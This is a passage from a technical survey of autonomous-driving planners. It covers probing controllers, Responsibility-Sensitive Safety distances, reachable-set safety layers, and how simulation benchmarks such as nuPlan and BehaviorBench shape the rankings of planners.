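- AIG-MPC probes, but its safety limits do not depend on how much it knows.
- D-MPPI combines path integral control with learning about the driver, and accounts for how its own moves affect what it learns.
- ID-SMPC tries to reduce uncertainty while allowing for a safety filter that may override it.

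Each of the five ran 500 times in a lane merge and 500 times at an intersection without signals, which makes 5,000 simulations:

| Controller | Merge: success | Merge: collisions | Merge: time | Intersection: success | Intersection: collisions | Intersection: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity-aware | 94.6% | 1.2% | 5.97 s | 93.2% | 1.4% | 7.45 s |
| D-MPPI | 92.6% | 1.4% | 5.50 s | 91.6% | 1.6% | 6.48 s |
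| ID-SMPC | 91.4% | 1.6% | 5.73 s | 90.4% | 1.6% | 8.65 s |
| AIG-MPC | 86.6% | 3.0% | 5.72 s | 84.4% | 3.2% | 7.14 s |
| RA-MPPI | 85.6% | 3.2% | 6.06 s | 82.6% | 3.8% | 7.80 s |

ID-SMPC clearly leads RA-MPPI and AIG-MPC, but its lead over D-MPPI is uncertain because the two differ by only one collision in 500 runs (six against seven, or 1.2% against 1.4%). D-MPPI was also faster in both scenarios, and it ran with the settings from its original paper, while Wang and colleagues tuned the other three for these tests. Greater clarity doesn't fully explain the ranking. In the merge, ID-SMPC and AIG-MPC both had an average clarity of 0.62, but ID-SMPC's success rate was almost 5 percentage points higher.

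A further set of 2,880 runs, with varying levels of uncertainty and sensor noise, shows what each part of the controller contributes:

| Version | Success | Collisions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on its best estimate | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Fixed safety margin, no probing | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probing, no adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Full controller | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

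The order matches the worked merge. Acting on the best estimate is fast but dangerous, and a fixed allowance for uncertainty is safe but slow. The full controller recovers most of the lost time but does not have the fewest collisions. It saves time by reducing its margin as it becomes more confident, so it will leave too little room when it is confident and wrong. This can happen when a driver seems cooperative for three seconds and then accelerates, because the formula contains the variance of the estimate but not its actual error.

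The tests involved only one other vehicle at a time. Computing each plan took 0.32 s in the merge and 0.65 s at the intersection, but the controller was meant to update every 0.1 s.

### Is it acceptable to probe people on public roads?

Drivers already test one another's intentions in traffic. For example, a driver may edge out of a side street to see whether anyone will let them in, and few people would object. It would be odd to forbid an automated vehicle from doing the same, especially if it would otherwise wait at the junction and hold up everyone behind it.

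Some probes have less to do with the car's own journey. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulates an automated car that tests how fast the driver behind it wants to go. A driver stuck behind a car at 20 m/s can't show that they would prefer 25 m/s, so passive observation put the desired speed at 19.9 m/s. When the car alternated 5 s of observation with 5 s of probing, its estimate reached 23.6 m/s after 50 s. If the estimate is high enough, the car slows down in front of the driver until they move to the faster lane. This is meant to improve traffic flow, and the driver may benefit. But the driver has not agreed to take part, and would probably see only a car that keeps changing speed and then blocks the way.

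There is little evidence about how drivers would react to probing. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether drivers accept it, but they warn that it could make a defensive driver more aggressive, which would change the trait the probe was supposed to measure. People in Sagheb's experiments learned to avoid or ignore cars that tried to influence them, so probes may also become less informative as drivers get used to them.

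The total risk from probing other drivers' intent grows with the size of the fleet. If 10,000 automated cars each probed ten times an hour for ten hours a day, they would make a million probes a day. If one probe in a million caused a collision, the fleet would cause one collision a day on average. A human driver who edges forward takes a similar risk, but a company can decide how often every car in its fleet does so.

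The planner should at least count the other driver's losses. In the worked merge, edging over was 1.6 units better than watching. If edging over makes the other driver brake and lose 2 units, watching scores higher under a joint objective that weighs both drivers equally.

A bonus for information can outweigh a small risk of collision, so safety needs a stricter rule. A reasonable standard is that a move must leave a safe continuation for every intent or trait the planner considers possible, including the one the move is meant to rule out. Contingency games apply this standard to the opening shared by all their plans. Edging slowly towards a gap can meet it if the ego vehicle has room to return. Braking sharply to test whether the driver behind is paying attention does not, because a distracted driver is the one most likely to hit the car.

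## Avoiding a collision when the inferred intent is wrong

A contingency plan keeps a safe maneuver available for each intent the planner includes. It does not protect against a driver whose intent the planner omits or has already ruled out. Engineers therefore add methods that aim to keep the ego vehicle from colliding even when the inferred intent is wrong.

### One left turn, four mistakes

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction with no green arrow. Its front bumper is 3 m from the oncoming lane. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it needs 4 s to cover the 16 m that bring its rear bumper clear of that lane. An oncoming car is 45 m from the crossing point and travelling at 15 m/s, so it will arrive in 3 s if it keeps that speed. Its driver has just braked lightly. The planner considers that the driver may intend either to go straight on or to turn left,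 which would take the car out of the ego vehicle's way.

The driver may intend something that is not on the planner's list, such as stopping outside a shop just past the junction. The car slows, as it would for a left turn, and then comes straight through. The planner's probabilities do not show that an intent is missing, because they always add up to 100% across the listed intents. For example, if a left turn and going straight on both start at 50%, and the slowdown has a likelihood of 0.01 for the left turn and 0.001 for going straight on, the planner gives the left turn 91%, although neither intent explains the driver's behaviour well.

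The planner may also have the true intent on its list but give it too little probability. Suppose it takes ten readings a second, and each is 1.5 times as likely if the driver is turning left as if the driver is not. If the planner treats the readings as independent, one second of readings raises its belief in a left turn from 50% to 98%. But ten readings of one touch on the brake pedal are largely the same piece of evidence. If they are equivalent to only two independent readings, the belief should be 69%.

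More evidence does not help if all of it is misleading. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues with a driver stuck behind an automated car, the planner that only observed the driver underestimated the driver's desired speed. Observing for longer would not have corrected the estimate, even though the planner's list of 30 possible values included some much closer to the true speed.

A driver's intent can also change. For example, a driver may plan to turn left, see that the side street is closed, and continue straight. Better inference would not have prevented the ego vehicle's mistake, because its belief was correct when it set off.

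Finally, the planner may infer the driver's intent correctly but be wrong about how they will respond. Suppose it knows the driver is going straight on and expects them to slow down for the turning ego vehicle. A driver who brakes at 1.9 m/s² from the outset would give the ego vehicle the 4 s it needs. A driver who reacts after 1 s has to brake at 3.3 m/s², and one who looks up from a phone after 2 s has to brake at 7.5 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

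The consequences of any of these mistakes depend on when the ego vehicle discovers it. For about the first 1.4 s, the vehicle can brake at 4 m/s² and stop short of the oncoming lane. After that, it will end up in the other car's path and must either cross quickly or rely on the other driver to avoid a collision.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

One way to deal with these mistakes is to keep a distance that is safe for any intent. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such distances called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and they started from five common-sense rules:

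1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

For the first rule, they consider the worst case they think a driver should allow for. The car ahead brakes hard, and the car behind accelerates throughout its response time before it starts to brake. The safe distance is

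*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind and *v*₂ that of the car ahead, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the highest acceleration during the response, *b* is the least braking the car behind will then apply, and *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the car ahead.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s. The car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 21 m during the response, reaches 22 m/s, and needs another 60.5 m to stop, for a total of 81.5 m. If the car ahead may brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m, so the safe distance is 56.5 m. If the car ahead brakes at no more than 4 m/s², it takes at least 50 m to stop, so the safe distance is 31.5 m.

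The proof that the car behind never hits the car ahead works by induction. No collision can happen while the distance is safe. Once it stops being safe, the car behind must brake after its response time, and the formula leaves just enough room for that. The proof holds only if the car ahead does not brake harder than *B* and does not reverse.

The 25 m between the two answers therefore comes entirely from an assumption about how hard the car ahead can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the car behind cannot know the true value of *B*. Assuming a high value covers more cases but makes the car drive more defensively, and with no limit on *B* it would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. The researchers want regulators to set the values.

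Suppose the ego vehicle follows at 31.5 m and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² after all. If the ego vehicle responds as badly as the formula permits, it hits the other car at about 14 m/s. If it instead holds its speed during the response time and then also brakes at 8 m/s², it stops 11.5 m behind the other car. Responding faster is a sounder way to shorten the following distance than assuming that the car ahead won't brake hard. With a response time of 0.3 s, the ego vehicle needs only 34 m even if the car ahead may brake at 8 m/s².

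RSS has similar rules for sideways movement and for crossing routes. At a junction, a car without priority may enter if the car with priority can still stop in time. With the values used above, a car at 15 m/s may need 52 m to stop. The ego vehicle must therefore not turn in front of the car 45 m away, even if it is 98% sure that the car will turn left. Where another car's route is unknown, RSS requires a response that is proper for every possible route. This protects against errors when the planner has left out the true intent or is overconfident, or when the other driver changes their mind, as long as the true route is on the map.

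Checking that the other driver has room to stop does not prevent a collision if that driver fails to brake. When the oncoming car is 55 m away, the ego vehicle is allowed to go because the driver has room to stop. If the driver never brakes, the car will reach the crossing point in 3.7 s, which is 0.3 s before the ego vehicle has cleared it.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the approach of the same name (RSS), describes the aim of RSS as rules that guarantee collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem. The theorem covers every kind of collision only if everyone cooperates. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to help human drivers, states that the guarantee applies when all road users comply. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to comply at all times.

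### Reachable sets and fail-safe trajectories

A planner can calculate every place another road user could get to, called the reachable set, instead of using a fixed rule for each type of encounter. Suppose the oncoming car can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After 1 s it will be between 11 m and 16 m further on, a stretch of 5 m. After 3 s it could have stopped after 14 m or travelled as far as 54 m, a stretch of 40 m.

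If the ego vehicle's path never overlaps the positions other road users could reach at the same moment, no intent within the assumed limits can lead to a collision. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) demonstrated this check in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Their guarantee covers only the uncertainties and behaviours in the model.

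Exact sets take too long to compute. A later version instead uses simplified motion models that are certain to include everything a real road user could do, its researchers told Tech Briefs. This makes the sets larger than necessary but never too small.

The difficulty is that the sets grow so fast that they soon cover most of the road, which would bring back the frozen robot problem. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, get round this by checking only the part of a plan that the vehicle is about to commit to. Their method works as a safety layer, a separate check on whatever the main planner proposes:

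1. The main planner proposes a path, usually based on what others will most likely do.
2. The layer computes the reachable sets of all other road users, assuming that they obey traffic law.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the vehicle can still certainly escape.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory. It prefers braking, and swerves into the next lane if braking isn't enough. The trajectory has to end in a state that the vehicle can keep safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
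5. If it finds one, the vehicle may follow the proposed path up to that point. If it does not, the vehicle continues with the last plan that passed, including its fail-safe ending.

The vehicle starts at a standstill, which is safe. If a later plan fails the safety check, the vehicle follows an earlier plan that passed, so it always has a safe plan to follow.

The layer cannot approve the whole left turn, because the oncoming car could reach the crossing point. It can approve the first 1.4 s of the turn followed by a stop at the edge of the oncoming lane. The ego vehicle begins to move while the layer keeps checking. If the oncoming car is moving very slowly by then, the layer may approve the rest of the turn. Otherwise the ego vehicle stops at the edge. Any of the four mistakes then delays the ego vehicle by a few seconds, provided that the other driver stays within the law.

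Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they replaced the main planner with a malicious one that picked random speeds and weaved from side to side. It drove the BMW at about 10 m/s towards a foam car, and the safety layer stopped the BMW directly in front of the obstacle. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, it swerved around a foam pedestrian. The BMW remained safe in every experiment, and each check in these three examples took 13–26 ms, fast enough to run between one plan and the next. The experiments show that a real car can carry out the escapes in time, but they are weaker evidence about surprises from real people, because all the moving road users were simulated.

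In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) extended the tests to critical situations in city traffic. Their goal is "legal safety", meaning that the vehicle causes no accident as long as other road users obey traffic law. According to the Technical University of Munich's statement *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the software looks three to six seconds ahead, and the team tested it in simulations built from drives through the city. The car drove only safe trajectories, even when its main planner did not account for other road users.

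### How often the layer would interfere

A layer that stopped the car every few seconds would be safe but useless. To measure this, Pek and Althoff recorded a person driving the BMW along a 17 km route near Munich four times in afternoon traffic. Afterwards they ran the layer on the recordings, as if the driver's inputs were the main planner's proposals. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.6%. If the checks were evenly spaced, the layer would have been in control for about 23 s of a 23-minute drive. The percentages they report for each cause work out as follows:

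| Why the check failed | Checks | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the car ahead | 26 | yes |
| The sensors gave too uncertain a picture | 18 | yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | yes |
| The software had no right-of-way rules | 33 | no |
| The solver failed to find an existing escape | 14 | no |
| A car ahead drove off the map into a parking area | 7 | no |

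More than half of the interventions were false alarms. The longest lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by about 30%, which Pek and Althoff think passengers would not notice immediately. Pek's doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), reports user studies in which the layer seemed to make passengers feel safer and more comfortable. Those studies used adaptive cruise control, so they provide little evidence about junctions.

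The low rate is encouraging for ordinary driving but is weak evidence about left turns, because the BMW had the right of way on most of the route and seldom had to find a gap in other traffic. The most common false alarm occurred because the layer lacked right-of-way rules. For example, it raised an alarm when the BMW began a right turn and an oncoming car could turn left into the same road. Adding the rules would remove that alarm, but the layer would then rely on the oncoming driver to obey them.

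### Putting a limit on the probability of a collision

Some planners accept a small, stated risk of collision instead of ruling out every possible collision. Zhou, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Multi-Policy Behavior Estimation and Receding-Horizon Trajectory Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, forecast a separate path for each intent of each nearby car, taking the ego vehicle's plan into account. They spread some uncertainty around each predicted position and weight it by the belief in that intent. The ego vehicle must then keep out of any area where the weighted value exceeds a limit (they give 0.1% as an example). They showed in simulated junctions that the method can run in real time.

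A planner that acts on the most likely intent would turn left if it were 98% sure that the other car won't go straight on. A planner with a limit of 0.1% would wait, because the remaining 2% chance is far above that limit. It therefore avoids moves that would be dangerous under an unlikely intent, but doesn't wait indefinitely because of an intent with almost no probability.

However, the limit is only as reliable as the belief it uses. After another second of similar readings, a planner that treats every reading as independent calculates a 0.03% chance that the car will go straight on, and turns. If each second of readings really carries as much information as two independent readings, the chance is 16%. The limit also doesn't cover an intent missing from the list, because the planner assigns it no probability.

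The example limit of 0.1% is also looser than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues apply it to the probability density, which makes it a limit per square metre. An ego vehicle that covers 10 m² could run a risk of about 1% at a given moment without exceeding it. Even a true 0.1% risk would be high, since a car that made ten left turns a day at that limit could expect a collision about every 100 days.

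### Forecasts that widen after a surprise

A planner can detect that its model of a driver is failing even without a better explanation. Fisac and colleagues in 2018 and Tian and colleagues in 2022 worked on predictions that widen when people depart from the model. The constant *β* from section 2 sets how closely the model assumes people stick to the best way of driving. The planner can, for example, infer *β* along with the driver's intent instead of fixing it.

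Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 100% to the oncoming driver intending to turn left. At each step, the driver can either slow down or keep their speed, which carries a penalty of 4 points. The model puts the probability of keeping speed at 1.8% if *β* = 1 and 31% if *β* = 0.2. The planner initially assigns a probability of 90% to *β* = 1 and 10% to *β* = 0.2, so it forecasts a 5% chance that the car will keep its speed.

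The car keeps its speed. This was much more likely under the lower *β*, so the probability of that *β* rises from 10% to 66%, and the forecast chance that the car will keep its speed again rises to 21%. After the car does so a second time, the chance rises to 30%. The planner still has not inferred that the driver is heading for a shop, but it no longer relies on the left turn.

This makes the ego vehicle cautious around people who behave oddly and lets it move freely around everyone else. But it only becomes cautious after a driver has departed from the model. If a driver slows exactly like someone turning left, then accelerates straight on when the ego vehicle is already in the lane, the warning comes too late. The planner's options for *β* must also include a low enough value, or the forecast will stay too narrow however strangely the driver behaves.

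Newer planners use related ideas. BIBeR's confidence check (section 5) also depends on how well a forecast fits the driver's motion. The clarity-aware controller (section 6) widens its margin when its estimate of a driver is uncertain, but a poor fit alone does not widen the margin.

### How much room each method needs

Reachable sets and RSS don't depend on guessing what a driver wants, but they can keep the car from moving. Planners that infer intent get through traffic but have no guarantee. The left turn shows what is at stake. If the ego vehicle needs 4 s to clear the lane and the oncoming car is doing 15 m/s, these are the shortest distances at which each method would let it go:

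| Method | Oncoming car at least | What could still cause a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable set | 76 m | the driver accelerates at more than 2 m/s² |
| Constant-speed forecast | 60 m | the driver accelerates at all |
| RSS | 52 m | the driver doesn't start braking within 1 s |
| Ego-conditioned prediction of gentle braking | 45 m | the driver doesn't start braking at once |
| Belief that the driver will turn left | no minimum | the driver does anything else |

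If the oncoming cars are 67 m apart, a planner that waits for a reachable set to clear will stay at the junction until the stream ends, while one that uses a constant-speed forecast can take the first gap. Some caution is justified, because some drivers do speed up to close a gap. But the 76 m allowance covers every driver doing so, and people behind the ego vehicle would soon lose patience.

RSS is a deliberate compromise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the rule that a careful driver may change lanes only if everyone else can continue undisturbed, because a car following it would block traffic. Their own formula can still require a larger gap than other drivers leave. In the merging example from section 1, both cars travel at 4 m/s. With the values used above, each needs 8.5 m to the car ahead, so the ego vehicle would need a gap of 22 m, including its own length. The driver who makes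 room leaves 9 m. Reducing the ego vehicle's response time to 0.3 s lowers the required gap to about 16 m, but the driver behind still needs 8.5 m because their response time is unchanged.

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own method, which predicts the set of all legal movements and so leaves out a driver who runs a red light. They note that their prediction can adjust once a particular road user has broken a rule, but this helps only if the violation comes early enough. Both approaches rely on assumptions about other road users, though the assumptions differ.

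### A cooperative planner inside a safety layer

Most engineers combine both approaches by letting a planner that infers intent drive the car and putting a safety layer around it. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the standard form, called a simplex architecture. A decision module monitors an RSS condition. If the condition fails, the module switches from the main planner to a simple backup controller, which carries out the prescribed response, usually braking. It switches back only when the condition holds with some margin, to avoid rapid switching between the two. Engineers can then prove properties of the small backup controller without having to verify the complicated planner.

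Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018) applied this design to cooperation in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*. Their planner looks for the joint motion that is best for everyone and assumes that others will do their part. It also estimates the probability that this assumption is correct, starting at 50%. Every second, it halves the probability that the assumption is wrong if the others have behaved roughly as expected, and halves the probability that it is correct if they haven't. Once giving way would require braking at more than 3 m/s², the planner continues with the cooperative plan only if the probability that the assumption is correct is above 95%. Reaching that level from 50% takes four consecutive seconds of expected behaviour, and one second of unexpected behaviour then lowers the probability to about 48%. Alongside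 the planner, an RSS check runs 100 times a second and can trigger an emergency stop.

In a simulation of a narrow stretch of road, two cars that each predicted the other would keep a constant speed both stopped, and neither got through. Two cars with the cooperative planner passed smoothly. When the other driver ignored the ego vehicle, the planner detected this and the ego vehicle gave way early, without needing an emergency manoeuvre.

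A second scenario tested a wrong belief. The other car had priority at a junction and drove straight on, but the researchers set the planner's probability that it would turn right to 99%. The ego vehicle drove as though it did not have to give way, then braked late. When the planner instead had a 99% probability that the car would go straight, the ego vehicle adapted smoothly from the start. As the design intends, the wrong inference reduced comfort rather than causing a collision. Naumann and colleagues show only individual runs, so their results don't establish how often braking this late would fail to prevent a collision.

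More recent results suggest that a check need not reduce progress much. In the tests described in section 5, the filtered version of BIBeR scored higher than the unfiltered one. But its constant-speed filter is far weaker than RSS or a reachable set, and it gives no guarantee when other drivers change speed.

In the combined design, a layer strict enough to rule out every collision would also rule out the moves that make cooperative planning worthwhile. The ego vehicle might edge towards a gap, stop when the layer intervenes, and try again, which would confuse the driver it was negotiating with. A planner can avoid some of this by accounting for the layer when it chooses a move, as ID-SMPC (one of the probing controllers in section 6) does.

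The safety layer also usually works from the same sensor data as the planner. Pek and Althoff assume the vehicle detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into the field of view. Talos classified Skynet as a group of static objects, and a safety layer that received the same classification would have approved the same path.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding a crash

Most guarantees in this field are that the automated vehicle won't cause an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that only a car kept off the road can be guaranteed never to be in one. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway has others on every side and can't stop one of them from steering into it.

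RSS therefore separates the two questions. Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if they failed to respond properly once the situation became dangerous. In the left turn with the oncoming car 55 m away, the oncoming driver would be responsible if they were looking at a phone and never braked. Assigning them responsibility would not reduce the injuries to the ego vehicle's passengers. A court might also disagree, since drivers who turn left generally have to give way to oncoming traffic.

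Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian standing at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed and assume that the pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible. A human driver who saw a child looking the other way would probably slow down, and a planner that infers intent could do the same. Inference is worth keeping inside a safety layer because it can make the car more careful than the rules require.

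The fifth rule requires the car to avoid a collision even when someone else would be to blame for it. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* (RSS) gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must veer into the next lane, even across lane markings, if it can do so without another collision. But the RSS test for an escape assumes that the other road user will carry on as they are, so the duty depends on a simple forecast that may also be wrong.

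A safety layer can even cause a crash that is another driver's fault. When Pek and Althoff's layer plans to brake in its own lane, it ignores the cars behind, since the law requires them to keep their distance. If it brakes hard at a false alarm and a tailgater hits the automated car, the tailgater is at fault, but the crash would not have happened without the layer. Tests that count only collisions that are the automated car's fault, such as those of Interactive Joint Planning in section 5, would leave this crash out.

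## Testing these planners in simulation

Most results in the preceding sections come from simulation, where crashes hurt no one and a planner can repeat the same merge a thousand times. But a planner's score depends on how the simulated drivers behave, so changing their behavior can reverse the ranking of two planners.

### One merge in three kinds of test

Suppose a car with sensors recorded the line of traffic from the merging example while staying in its own lane, and the gaps in that traffic stayed at 6 m. Engineers can use the recording in three kinds of test.

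In an open-loop test, the software predicts where the recorded cars will go, and engineers measure only how far each prediction is from the recorded position. If the gaps between cars stay at 6 m in the recording, a forecast that they will is exactly right. A forecast that a driver would open the gap for a merging car may also be right, but the recording cannot confirm it because nobody merged.

In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the ego vehicle, and each action changes the situation it faces next. The simplest version replays the other cars' recorded movements. If the ego vehicle edges over, the driver behind the gap carries on at 4 m/s as though nothing were there. The alternative is reactive traffic, in which simulated drivers respond to the ego vehicle according to some rule. The rule makes a large difference:

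| Other drivers | Planner that waits for a 9 m gap | Planner that edges over and merges only if the gap opens | Planner that merges regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | waits | edges over, then returns | collides |
| All yield | waits | merges after about 3 s | merges at once |
| 70% yield | waits | merges in 70% of runs | collides in up to 30% of runs |

In replayed traffic, the cooperative planner gains nothing by edging over and loses some time. If everyone yields, the reckless planner scores best because it has as few collisions as the cooperative one and is 3 s faster. The cooperative planner does better only when some drivers yield and others don't.

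The most common reactive traffic uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). In the nuPlan simulator, each IDM car starts at its recorded position and speed and follows the centre of its lane. It reacts to the ego vehicle only when the ego vehicle is the car ahead, so a planner gains nothing by negotiating but can rely on the IDM car to brake if the ego vehicle cuts in. nuPlan's pedestrians and cyclists do not react at all. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by nuPlan's developers, explains that these road users are often uncooperative and therefore hard to model.

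### How nuPlan and interPlan choose scenarios and compute scores

The usual set of ordinary nuPlan scenarios has up to 100 examples of each of 14 types. To build the hard set, researchers ran PDM-Closed, the simple constant-velocity planner from section 1, on 100 scenarios of each type and kept the 20 of each type with the lowest scores. A planner with different weaknesses will therefore tend to look better than PDM-Closed on this set, even if the two are equally good overall. The scenarios are also hard for many reasons besides another driver's unclear intent.

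interPlan's creators instead altered scenarios by hand to include parked vehicles in the way, jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic. The set of 30 lane changes has ten each in light, medium and heavy traffic. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes tests on all 335 interPlan scenarios with IDM traffic and warns that IDM reactions can be unnatural.

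Both benchmarks score a scenario in roughly this way:

score = (checks for serious failures) × (weighted average of graded measures)

The graded measures include progress, comfort and time to collision. A serious failure, such as a bad at-fault collision, leaving the road, driving the wrong way or making almost no progress, reduces the whole scenario's score to zero, so a planner that freezes can score as badly as one that crashes. In a set of 30 scenarios, a single zero can lower the average score by up to 3.3 points, so small differences between planners may depend on one scenario. On the lane changes, no version of INTERACT failed any of the checks, so its gain from ego-conditioned prediction there did not come from avoiding a zero.

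Some of nuPlan's measures also depend on how the human drove in the recording. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that these measures lower the scores of planners that don't imitate the human, even when they drive well. A cooperative planner could lose points for a good merge that the human never attempted. Changing the measures would fix this without changing the simulator.

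### What happens when the simulated drivers change

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM drivers with a neural network trained to generate realistic traffic. It controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, and the rest replay their recordings. These are some of the scores out of 100:

| Planner | Ordinary, IDM | Ordinary, learned traffic | Hard, IDM | Hard, learned traffic |
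|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |

The first row repeats the path that the human drove. In IDM traffic, it scores 16 points less than PDM-Closed on the ordinary scenarios. This is a little unfair to the human, because a fixed path cannot adjust when the simulated cars do something new. Even so, a real drive would not score so badly if IDM traffic were very close to the original traffic. At one junction, for example, an IDM car always forced its way through where the learned driver yielded.

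PlanTF and Diffusion-Planner learned to drive by imitating recorded drivers. Both outscore PDM-Closed on the hard set only once the traffic changes, and Peng and colleagues conclude that learned planners are better at interaction. But their traffic model also learned from recorded drivers, and some of the cars still replay the recording, so the simulation is more like the imitation planners' training data. *CaRL* (2025) shows how much this similarity can matter. Imitation planners scored 85 to 90 in replayed traffic but had trouble adapting to IDM drivers, while PDM-Closed scored over 92 with both.

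Hagedorn and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025 with a different learned traffic model. According to a summary in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, they found that tests with IDM traffic overestimate how well planners drive, by an amount that depends on the planner. Most learned planners in Peng's tests did better without IDM, so the two studies agree that IDM distorts comparisons but disagree on whether it raises or lowers scores.

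A newer benchmark, BehaviorBench, tests planners with several kinds of driver. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* and took its starting situations from Waymo's recordings. To find interactive situations, they scored each recording on features such as how many other paths crossed the ego vehicle's, how many cars were within 40 m and how often a collision was less than 3 s away. They halved the score if the ego vehicle didn't need to turn or change lanes, then kept the 1,000 highest-scoring recordings.

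The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers all use one neural network, with different weights on its rewards. A planner scores zero unless it reaches its goal without leaving the road or causing a collision. A successful run then earns a score for comfort and for how well the car keeps to its lane. These are the results on the interactive scenarios, again out of 100:

| Planner | Replay | IDM | Self-play | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
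|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 20.7 | 24.1 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| Self-play policy | 37.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.5 | 42.6 | 40.1 |
| Both combined | 52.4 | 57.1 | 74.0 | 53.2 | 47.0 | 39.1 |

The self-play policy learned by driving among copies of itself. The combined planner uses PDM-Closed and switches to the self-play policy when PDM-Closed finds no acceptable path.

All three planners had more trouble with cautious drivers than with aggressive ones, probably because cautious drivers block the way and the ego vehicle scores nothing if it does not reach its goal. A benchmark that added only aggressive drivers would miss this problem.

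Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the drivers they trained with. The self-play policy scored 14 points more in self-play traffic than in IDM traffic. However, PDM-Closed, which never trained with other drivers, also scored 5 points more, so part of the difference arises because self-play traffic is easier.

### Is a constant-velocity forecast good enough?

In their INTERACT paper, Distelzweig and colleagues report that the strongest nuPlan planners that reason about other road users still used constant-velocity forecasts, and that more sophisticated predictions had not made planners drive better. Their own results qualify this slightly. CoPlanner and HYPE, which use learned predictions, beat PDM-Closed on the ordinary scenarios by about 1 point and half a point respectively, a small gain for predicting how everyone will respond.

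One interpretation is that planners don't need to infer intent. If a planner renews a constant-velocity forecast ten times a second, the forecast reflects some evidence of intent, because a car that begins to slow soon gets a slower forecast. This may be enough in light traffic.

The better explanation is that these tests rarely require intent inference. IDM drivers have few intents to infer because they never change lanes or decide whether to let someone in. This explanation also fits the results in section 5, where ego-conditioned forecasts helped INTERACT on the lane changes but made no real difference on the hard set.

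PDM-Closed does very badly on BehaviorBench, but this does not settle the question, because PDM-Closed cannot change lanes and many of the interactive scenarios require it. The self-play policy that beat PDM-Closed also has no separate step for inferring intent, although it may have learned to do something similar internally.

Learned predictors may also fail just when interaction matters most. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated emergency vehicles crossing red lights and passing through queues, which in some cases made surrounding drivers pull over or change lanes. None of the seven learned predictors tested was more accurate on average than a constant-velocity forecast. The test was open-loop and had only seven episodes, and the researchers did not retrain the predictors for such traffic. The result is evidence that learned forecasts transfer poorly to unusual situations,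 but a good forecast could still be useful in them.

### What driving models represent before a collision

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, published in June 2026, studied the question another way, by using linear probes to look inside a learned planner. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a network's internal values as input. The paper used probes to predict which square of an 8 × 8 grid around the ego vehicle another car would occupy one to four seconds later. If a probe predicts this more accurately from the internal values than from the raw input, the network has made that information easier to use.

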